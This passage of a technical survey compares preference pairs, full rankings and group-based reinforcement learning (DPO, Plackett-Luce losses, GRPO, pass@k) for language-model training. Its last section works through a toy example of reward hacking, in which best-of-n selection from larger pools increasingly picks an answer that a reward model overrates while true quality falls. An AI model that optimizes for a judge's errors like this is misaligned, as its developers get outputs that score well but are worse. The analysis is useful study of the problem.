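This result seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that best-against-worst pairs from large pools harm DPO. The source of the responses may explain the difference. The worst of 200 answers from one model is probably a rare failure, whereas the worst of 30 answers from models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters is more likely to be a weak model's ordinary attempt. The two studies differ in both pool size and the variety of responses, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each one matters.

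The fixed Qwen pairs helped the language model most, even though Huang and Goyal's fixed pairs did harm. One possible reason is that the two Qwen models belong to the same family, so their answers may differ less in style. But the Qwen pairs were poor training data for reward models, and they did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO. With those two methods, random pairs performed very well if there were enough of them, so the advantage of a wide gap depends partly on the training method.

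When labels are scarce, the two methods that predict the gap come closest to providing a large pool, because the judge evaluates only two of the 30 responses. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs, so the judge evaluates 10,000 to 20,000 responses instead of 120,000. However, the developer must generate 150,000 to 300,000 responses, compared with 120,000 for the random pairs. The method therefore saves money only if judging a response costs much more than generating one.

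## Is a ranking of the whole pool worth more than one pair?

A preference pair uses only two responses from the pool and discards the judge's assessment of the rest. A full ranking of n responses uses them all and gives n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs overlap, so they contain much less information than the same number of separate comparisons. With the noisy Plackett-Luce judge, training on a full ranking has the same target model as training on one random pair, and the main benefit of the ranking is a less noisy training signal.

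### Pairs that repeat each other

If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no information. Six separate comparisons among four responses have 64 possible outcomes, and only 24 of them are consistent with a ranking. Pairs can also be correlated when neither determines the other. Suppose three responses are equally good and the judge orders them at random. A beats C in half of all rankings, but in two-thirds of those where A beats B, because A is more likely to rank first in those.

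This dependence caused the InstructGPT reward model to overfit within a single pass, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI had first split its rankings of 4 to 9 responses into pairs and shuffled the pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could produce eight separate updates from the same text.

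OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses in a single update. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot. The change also used less compute, because the reward model scored each of the nine responses only once, whereas processing 36 pairs separately takes 72 scores. Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight. If OpenAI had added up the losses instead, a ranking of nine would have counted six times as much as a ranking of four.

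### One loss for the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's ranking. For the order A, B, C,

loss = −ln(exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))) − ln(exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))))

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.49, and the loss is 0.41 + 0.31 = 0.72.

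Splitting the same ranking into Bradley-Terry pairs gives three losses: 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C and 0.13 for A over C. The probability behind each loss is correct under the Plackett-Luce model, but adding the losses wrongly treats the pairs as independent. This gives a 13% chance to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots, says that splitting "keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking".

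Either loss can also train the language model directly, with DPO's implicit reward in place of r. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett-Luce loss this way. With two responses, this loss is the DPO loss.

### How many separate pairs is a ranking worth?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the full Plackett-Luce loss with a loss that splits each ranking into pairs, using a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Both losses recover the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. With plenty of data, the full loss is more precise because it uses the true probability of each ranking. Their error bounds for limited data favor split pairs, because only the bound for the full loss grows with n², but they attribute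 this to a loose proof. In their simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full loss had the smaller error with both four and nine responses, and its advantage was larger with nine.

When responses are nearly equal in quality, we can calculate how much the kinds of label differ in the precision they provide. For each kind, the table shows how many separate pairs, each with two fresh responses, would give a reward model of this type the same precision as one label.

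| Pool size n | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of the winner only | Worth of the ranking, split into pairs | Worth of the ranking, Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 120 | 1.9 | 21.2 | 25.2 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but is worth only about 12 separate pairs. Ranking still saves reading, since a labeler would have to read 24 responses to judge 12 separate pairs. Splitting the ranking into pairs for training wastes about 6% of the information with four responses and 12% with nine, so the choice of loss function matters much less than the decision to collect a ranking.

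If the judge names only the winner, the label is always worth less than two pairs, however large the pool. This fits a result in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018): when each round reveals only the winner of a small group, the number of rounds needed to find the best item in a collection is of the same order for every group size. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves the equivalent for learning a full order. The search for the best item is faster when each round reveals the top few items in order. A large pool is therefore of little use for training a reward model unless the judge reports more than the winner. For imitation, a larger pool helps because it improves the examples themselves.

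Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use another property of the Plackett-Luce model, that comparisons with no response in common are independent. A ranking of eight responses therefore contains four independent comparisons, such as the first-listed response against the second and the third against the fourth. If the list consists of four copies of A and four copies of B, one ranking gives four independent comparisons of A with B. In their theory, this reduces the number of rankings the judge must supply roughly in proportion to n, the number of responses per ranking, as long as n is not too large.

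They then warn that the saving "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two answers independently. Someone who wrongly prefers answer B to answer A will presumably put all four copies of B on top, so the list gives no more information than one comparison.

The same objection applies to the table, though less severely, because the model does not include the relationship between one labeler's errors across the list. Long lists may also make people less careful, so the figures for nine and 16 responses are optimistic.

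### Where each loss pushes

Suppose the judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D and DPO training has just begun, so that every implicit reward is zero. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each response up or down, scaled so that the upward pushes add up to 1.

| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-and-worst pair | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best-and-random pair, on average | +1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
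| All six pairs | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Plackett-Luce ranking | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| Top two against bottom two | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When four responses are ranked from A (best) to D (worst), a best-and-worst pair puts all of the pressure on A and D, while the full ranking puts some of it on B and C. The Plackett-Luce loss pushes D down harder than it pushes A up, because D loses all three choices, whereas A wins the first and then drops out. C loses two choices and wins one, and these effects nearly cancel.

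The contrast grows as training continues. Once the implicit rewards have reached 2, 1, 0 and −1, the pair of A and D has lost most of its weight. If training uses all six pairs, the three pairs of neighbors (A and B, B and C, C and D) make up 74% of the total weight, up from 50% at the start. With a ranking, the model therefore keeps learning the finer distinctions after it has learned to tell the best from the worst.

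Ranking more responses does not increase selection pressure. With a Plackett-Luce judge and unlimited data, both ranking losses recover the judge's true rewards, so DPO's target is the same however many responses are ranked. In the good-and-bad example with β = 1, the share of good responses in the target stays at 75%, whereas it rises to 88% with best-and-worst pairs from pools of four. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gap across all pairs in a ranking stays at 1.13 standard deviations, while the average gap between the best and worst responses grows from 2.06 with four responses to 3.53 with 16.

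As with single pairs, this holds only if the judge sometimes contradicts itself. If the judge is a reward model, neither ranking loss has a finite optimum, so how far the trained model moves depends on when training stops.

### Groups of up to 16 responses

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, compared single pairs with larger groups on three open models that had already been supervised fine-tuned. They collected responses from 16 models, scored them with a reward model, and divided each group into a better half and a worse half. The losses don't use the order within each half, so a group of 16 supplies 64 comparisons instead of the 120 in a full ranking.

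The table gives average scores across tests of math, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Groups had 16 responses for the two smaller models and eight for the largest. "All pairs" averages the DPO loss over every pair of a better and a worse response. The last column gives the range for this loss and three other group losses.

| Model | Before | Random pair | Best-and-worst pair | All pairs | All four group losses |
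|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 31.8–32.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 50.9–52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 57.5–59.6 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that groups consistently beat single pairs, but this holds only for the two larger models, and only when the single pair is random. On Gemma, no group loss did better than a random pair. The best-and-worst pair is a stronger baseline. On the larger models, it achieves more than half of the gain from a random pair to all pairs. Using all pairs adds another 1.5 points for the 7B model and 1.2 for the 32B model. The 7B figure may overstate the benefit of the group loss, which was tuned over four values of β, while the paper's table lists only one for best-and-worst pairs.

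The groups also required more compute. Every method trained for the same number of steps on the same number of prompts, so a group of 16 meant processing eight times as many responses as a pair. Using single pairs from more prompts might have narrowed the gap.

With the 7B model, most of the group losses improved as the group grew from two responses to eight. At 16, they improved slightly more or got slightly worse. The all-pairs loss helps to explain this because its update for a group is the average of the updates that a random pair could have produced, so it points in the same direction with less noise. If A and B are the better half of a group of four, a random pair initially gives A a push of 0.5 half of the time and nothing otherwise, while the all-pairs loss gives it 0.25 every time. Once this noise is small compared with the differences between prompts, more responses can't help much.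 The makeup of the groups may also have mattered. If the smaller groups also came from the top and bottom of the reward scores, they contained more extreme responses than the larger ones.

All of these runs included an extra term that directly rewards the model for making the better responses more probable. This term was essential because DPO-style losses depend only on the difference between better and worse responses, so they can fall while both kinds of response become less probable. Without the term, and with β = 2, training on random pairs lowered Gemma's average score to 24.1, and training with a group loss that compares the averages of the two halves lowered it to 8.6. So larger groups do not by themselves make this kind of training more stable.

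Leng and colleagues also tested groups on math problems, where a program marked each of eight responses from Qwen3 4B as right or wrong. The average score was 45.7 with a random pair and between 46.6 and 47.6 with the group losses. The responses were not ranked, so the gain suggests that much of the benefit comes from using more responses and not from knowing their exact order.

Memory has been one obstacle to larger groups. The weight on each response depends on the others, so a simple implementation keeps the intermediate calculations for the whole group in memory. Leng and colleagues instead calculate all the weights in a first pass without storing the intermediate calculations, then process the responses one at a time. Peak memory use then hardly grows with group size, but training is somewhat slower.

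### When the ranking contains mistakes

A full ranking forces the judge to separate responses that are nearly equal. With the rewards of the sky answers, a Plackett-Luce judge gets the order of A and D wrong 5% of the time, but the order of any two neighbors wrong 27% of the time. Wu, Qian and colleagues change the loss to allow for such mistakes:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss for the observed ranking + ρ × loss for the worst possible ranking

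The developer sets ρ, which controls how much of the ranking to distrust. The worst ranking is the one to which the current model assigns the lowest probability, and it is the reverse of the model's own order. Finding it only requires sorting the responses, not checking all n! orders.

For three responses with implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the observed ranking has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the three rewards spread further apart. If the rewards stay evenly spaced, the robust loss is lowest when neighbors are about 2.6 apart and then rises again, so it keeps margins finite even when the judge's rankings are always consistent.

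In their first experiment, Wu, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses and tested how well the models ordered other responses. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With clean rankings, the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss scored higher than DPO on the 8B model (0.362 to 0.316) but lower on the 0.6B model (0.288 to 0.298).

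They then deliberately corrupted the training rankings. Swapping the two closest neighbors in every ranking lowered the 8B model's result only from 0.362 to 0.322, but moving a lower-ranked response to first place lowered it to 0.103. An error at the top does more harm because the first choice involves all four responses and accounts for 44% of the loss at the start of training. DPO scored lower still, at 0.039. A ranking with the wrong winner still has the other three responses in the right order, whereas a reversed pair contains no other comparison to learn from. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 reached 0.146.

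The second experiment tested pool size directly. The model generated two or four responses to each prompt during training, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

| Model | ρ | Reward model, n = 2 | Reward model, n = 4 | GPT-4, n = 2 | GPT-4, n = 4 |
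|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.02 | 62.9% | 64.1% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.05 | 56.2% | 61.7% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 67.2% | 65.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.02 | 66.0% | 65.2% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 69.5% | 71.9% | 27.7% | 28.9% |

With the ordinary loss, using four responses instead of two didn't improve either model, and GPT-4 rated the results slightly lower. With the best value of ρ for each model, four responses did better than two on both measures, but only by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Most of the improvement in GPT-4's ratings came from the robust loss, which also helped with pairs. The results are also sensitive to ρ. On the 8B model, four responses did slightly worse than two at ρ = 0.02.

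These results are less favorable to large pools than those of Leng and colleagues, perhaps partly because the teams used their pools differently. Comparing the better half of a group with the worse half leaves out most pairs that are close in rank. With four responses ranked A to D, it uses four pairs, of which only B and C are neighbors, while a full ranking uses all three pairs of neighbors. The responses in *GroupDPO*'s main experiments also came from 16 different models, so they probably differed more in quality than four responses from one model. When a judge cannot reliably separate similar responses, a coarse split may be a better training signal than a complete ranking.

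## What does group size do in reinforcement learning?

Group-based reinforcement learning uses every response in the pool, as a full ranking does, but it uses the reward values as well as their order. In its simplest form, a larger group only makes each update less noisy. Group size also changes what training optimizes when the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or rewards the best response in a group.

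### How a group becomes an update

GRPO turns the reward, r, of each of the G responses to a prompt into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. An optimization step then makes each response more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token in a response gets the same advantage. A filler sentence in a right answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

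*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) describes the full GRPO method, which adds a KL penalty and clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The group's mean reward replaces the critic, a second model that PPO trains to predict rewards. Lian reports that DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used groups of 64 responses.

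### The target without the division

The policy gradient is the change in the weights that raises the model's average reward fastest. To estimate it, we multiply each response's reward by the direction in which moving the weights makes that response more probable, then average over responses. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the expected result, because the directions average to zero. This happens because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once.

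The group mean is not quite a fixed number, because it includes the response's own reward. Let b be the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that

r − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (r − b)

The other responses are independent of this one, so subtracting b leaves the expected update unchanged. Without the division, the expected update is therefore the ordinary policy gradient times (G − 1)/G. That factor is 1/2 for groups of two and 15/16 for groups of 16. A higher learning rate cancels it. Optimizers such as Adam also largely cancel it, because they rescale updates by their recent size.

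How much noise a larger group removes depends on what the developer holds fixed. Most of the direction of each response's contribution to the update reflects incidental wording, so a simple model treats that direction as random. For group size G, the variance of the update relative to the square of its expected size is then proportional to 1/(G − 1) if the number of prompts is fixed, but to G/(G − 1) if the total number of responses is fixed.

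| Group size G | Expected update, as a share of the policy gradient | Noise with the same prompts (G = 2 is 1) | Noise with the same total responses (unlimited G is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 88% | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With the total number of responses fixed, moving from groups of two to groups of 16 nearly halves the variance, and larger groups barely reduce it further. This calculation ignores differences between prompts, which favor small groups because the same number of responses then covers more prompts.

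### What the division changes

If k of the G responses are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick prove that the update for a prompt equals this standard deviation times the difference between the average direction of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. Without division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier in both cases, but the division narrows the gap. In groups of eight, the multiplier for an even split is 1.5 times that for a single right answer with the division, and 2.3 times without it.

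Dividing therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Let p be the chance that a response is right. Without the division, training maximizes the average of p over all prompts. With the division and very large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), so a small gain in accuracy on a prompt counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)).

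Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives a weaker effect for smaller groups. The table shows how much a small gain counts on a prompt with a 10% success rate, compared with the same gain on a prompt with a 50% success rate.

| Group size G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |

When a recipe includes the division, group size therefore changes the target, though modestly. It changes how the model trades off one prompt against another, but the best result on any single prompt is still to be right every time.

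Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters on real problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total push with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

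In the same simulation, success on the hardest quarter of problems rose to 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Part of that difference may come from larger steps, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also gave each problem its own adjustable probability, so learning one problem could not affect another. In a language model, it can help or harm the others.

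### Groups of two and preference pairs

In a group of two, if one response is right and the other wrong, their advantages are exactly +1 and −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. Two responses are far too few to estimate p, but the advantages are still correct on average. A right response earns +1 only when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage is 1 − p. By the same reasoning, a wrong response has an expected advantage of −p. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves this result, which explains why the division has no effect on the target when G = 2.

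A group of two responses, one right and one wrong, works like a preference pair. A larger group averages over all its pairs of right and wrong responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the GRPO update is a positively weighted average of the same kind of pair updates that DPO uses.

Wu and colleagues attribute GRPO's strength to this contrast rather than to an accurate baseline. Right and wrong answers to the same prompt share much of their wording, so their directions are correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best weighting, the subtraction removes 64% of the variance.

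The paper's subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", overstates the similarity. Averages of the same pairs can point in different directions if the weights differ, and DPO gives a pair less weight once the model has separated its two responses. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO keeps generating new ones from the current model.

### Groups that give no signal

If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. All G responses are right with probability p^G and wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group gives no signal with probability

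p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a right answer | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Each large group also uses more responses, which weakens this argument for large groups. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Prism-GRPO* that getting one mixed group takes G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) responses on average, where G is the group size and p is the success rate. At 10% success, that is 11 responses with groups of two, 12 with groups of four, 14 with groups of eight and 20 with groups of 16. Small groups therefore produce more mixed groups from the same number of responses, although each one contains less information.

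The factor (G − 1)/G already accounts for the groups that give no signal. At 10% success with groups of four, two-thirds of groups contribute nothing, yet the expected update without the division is still 75% of the policy gradient. These groups make the updates more erratic but do not change the training target.

Larger groups make more sense when prompts are scarce, although a developer can also reuse prompts later. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) found no significant loss in performance from using each math problem up to 25 times, with the total amount of training data fixed. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted.

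On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that 59% of groups would give no signal at a group size of 4, 44% at 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. The model solved 11.2% of problems either never or always in 64 attempts. Some of these could probably still give a signal, although Bay and Yearick describe them as beyond the reach of any group size, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time.

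The share of uninformative groups can also rise during training, as the model learns to solve more problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and generates replacements. Dynamic sampling gave the fastest learning in Bay and Yearick's simulation but required 3.5 times as many responses. When Lian tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with groups of eight, it added more than 25% to the time per step and did not improve accuracy.

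Deng and colleagues break the ties instead. They train robot controllers in simulation, where a program can measure both whether the robot completes the task and how hard it bumps into other objects. They add up to 0.2 to the reward for careful movement, so a group of eight failures still has a best and a worst attempt, and every success still outranks every failure. Training reached the same success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts. They leave out the division because it would make small differences among failures count as much as the difference between failure and success.

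### Rewarding the best of a group

Ordinary GRPO rewards each response for its own quality. A developer who plans to generate several answers and use the best one may prefer to train for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This changes the training objective, much as training a model to imitate best-of-n winners does.

Suppose a model faces problems that it cannot tell apart. Method A solves 60% of them and method B solves the other 40%. The best policy for a single attempt is always to use A, but for two independent attempts it is to use A 60% of the time and B 40%. This mix solves 76% of the problems in two attempts, compared with 60% for always using A, but only 52% in one attempt. Training for pass@k therefore favors variety when the model is unsure which approach will work.

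It also moves effort toward hard problems. A small gain in accuracy on a problem with success rate p is weighted in proportion to k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, a gain at 10% success therefore counts 61 times as much as the same gain at 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives a ratio of at most 1.67.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first using reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k. In their method k equals the group size, so using a larger group also changes the target. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) separates the two numbers. The developer sets k for the target and can choose any group size G of at least k to control the noise.

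In their basic version, a right response gets a reward of k/G. A wrong one gets k/G times the chance that k − 1 of the other responses, picked at random, include a right answer. With G = 8 and k = 4, if only one response is right, it gets 0.50 and the wrong ones get 0.21. When five or more are right, any four responses include a right answer, so every response gets 0.50 and the group provides no contrast.

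*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives formulas for a version that also divides by a standard deviation. With the same G and k, the advantage of a correct response falls from 1.00 when it is the only correct one to 0.12 when half the group is correct. In ordinary GRPO, the advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.00.

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with different values of k and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems.

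| Trained for | Gemma 2 9B, pass@1 | Gemma 2 9B, pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| k = 2 | 21.5% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| k = 4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| k = G (Tang and colleagues) | 19.5% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 58.6% |

Raising k from 1 to 8 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.6 points on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama, but raised accuracy with 16 attempts by 5.8 and 5.1 points, respectively. On tests with one, two, four or eight attempts, the model trained for that number did best. A bonus for randomness in the model's output, a more common way to encourage variety, raised accuracy with 16 attempts by less than half as much. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k gradually during training can improve pass@k and still give strong single-attempt accuracy.

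For rewards that are not simply right or wrong, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k responses. This objective favors riskier policies. In a toy problem, the reward rose as a number approached 1 and dropped to zero above it. With a larger k, the best policy generated numbers closer to 1, because one good attempt could make up for several that exceeded it.

### Experiments that varied the group size

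Comparisons of group size in language models more often give each run the same number of prompts. This favors large groups because they get more responses and more compute.

Small groups can still do well. Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16 on tasks with checkable answers. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 12.5% is 2 divided by 16, so both runs went through the prompts equally often. Lian writes that Wu and colleagues compensated for the extra noise by putting more prompts in each batch.

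In Lian's own runs on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate when trained with groups of four than with groups of two. Groups of eight were only slightly better than groups of four. With groups of two, training fluctuated more and the model moved further from the reference model. A stronger KL penalty can limit that movement, but too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. DAPO, which has no KL penalty, performed poorly with groups of two.

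In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) compared groups of four and 16 responses on three models, training each configuration twice on GSM8K. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on two other sets of math problems.

| Model | GSM-Plus: before | G = 4 | G = 16 | Math-500: before | G = 4 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 75.7% |
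| Nemotron-4B | 9.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25.6% | 40.3% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 16.1% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that larger groups are not uniformly better. But across all eight math tests and three models, groups of 16 had the higher single-attempt accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons and tied in two. DeepSeek-7B's result on GSM-Plus is a striking exception. Many of the differences are small, and two training runs per configuration are too few to show whether they are real.

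Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on math problems with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. With the same number of distinct problems, groups of 32 had the lowest error rate. With the same amount of compute, small groups did better early in training and large groups did better later, so the best size depended on the compute budget. This is consistent with groups of only correct responses becoming more common as a model improves, though Tan and colleagues attribute it more generally to the trade-off between noise and compute.

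Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses to measure what the extra responses add to an update. They calculated the effective rank of the individual responses' contributions to the update, which is roughly the number of independent directions with substantial weight. It stayed at about two for every group size, although eight responses could have provided up to seven. They interpret this to mean that extra responses make the estimate of the same few directions more accurate. The model still learned faster with larger groups, as expected if extra responses mainly reduce noise.

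*Learning Without Critics?* (2025), by de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, tested GRPO outside language models, on five classic control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. Every run had the same budget of one million steps of experience, and each configuration ran ten times. Groups of eight, the smallest size tested, generally beat larger ones. Smaller groups allow more updates from the same experience, but their advantage mostly remained when the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of updates.

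These groups mixed episodes from different starting states, whereas GRPO for language models normally compares responses to the same prompt. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that smaller groups were less mixed, but this is doubtful because a random group of eight is on average as varied as a random group of 64. The result provides little evidence about how many responses to generate for each prompt.

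### When a reward model scores the group

All the language-model experiments above used answers that a program could check. Group size can play a different role when a reward model scores chat responses.

Continuous scores almost never tie, so nearly every group gives a signal, even a group of two. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the signal just as strong when the differences are trivial. If four responses score 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, the same range as for the four sky answers, whose rewards are one point apart.

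The division also makes the target depend on G in a new way. In a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ, so training raises the chance of beating another response from the same model. In a very large group, the size of the difference matters because each response's advantage is proportional to the distance between its reward and the average.

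Suppose a bold style of answer beats a cautious style by one point 60% of the time and loses by three points the other 40%. The cautious style's average reward is then 0.6 points higher. Training with groups of two would favor the bold style, while training with very large groups would favor the cautious one. Without the division, both group sizes would favor the cautious style.

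## When does a larger pool start to select the judge's errors?

The noisy judge in the earlier examples makes random mistakes, which weaken selection for quality but don't reverse it. A reward model's mistakes are consistent. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the model overrates, and that response wins unless another scores higher. Beyond some pool size, the judge's score can keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking.

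### A rare answer that the judge overrates

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge correctly ranks the good answer above the fair one, but it ranks the flawed answer slightly above both. It still looks reliable because when the model produces two different answers, the judge orders them correctly 92% of the time.

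With best-of-n, the fair answer wins only if all n responses are fair, which has a probability of 0.49^n. The flawed answer wins whenever the pool contains it, with a probability of 1 − 0.98^n. The good answer wins the remaining pools, so

expected quality = 0.9 × (0.98^n − 0.49^n) + 0.6 × 0.49^n + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98^n)

For n = 4, this is 0.9 × 0.865 + 0.6 × 0.058 + 0.4 × 0.078, or 0.84.

| Pool size n | Good wins | Fair wins | Flawed wins | Judge's average score | True average quality |
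|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 84.7% | 0.3% | 14.9% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 72.4% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Each extra response roughly halves the fair answer's share of wins, so almost all of the benefit comes early. The flawed answer's share rises by nearly two percentage points with each extra response, and it keeps rising long after the fair answer's share is close to zero. Going from four responses to five replaces fair winners with good ones in 2.9% of pools, which raises average quality by 0.0088, but it also replaces good winners with flawed ones in 1.8% of pools, which lowers it by 0.0092. Average quality therefore falls slightly at five responses and keeps falling as the pool grows. With 19 or more responses,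 selection does worse than taking a single response at random, and with 35 or more, the flawed answer wins most pools.

The judge's average score keeps rising as the pool grows, so it doesn't show when selection starts to favor the judge's errors. The result also depends on a small difference in scores. If the judge gave the flawed answer 0.61 instead of 0.64, the good answer would win every pool that contained it, and quality would rise towards 0.9.

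### Which errors do harm

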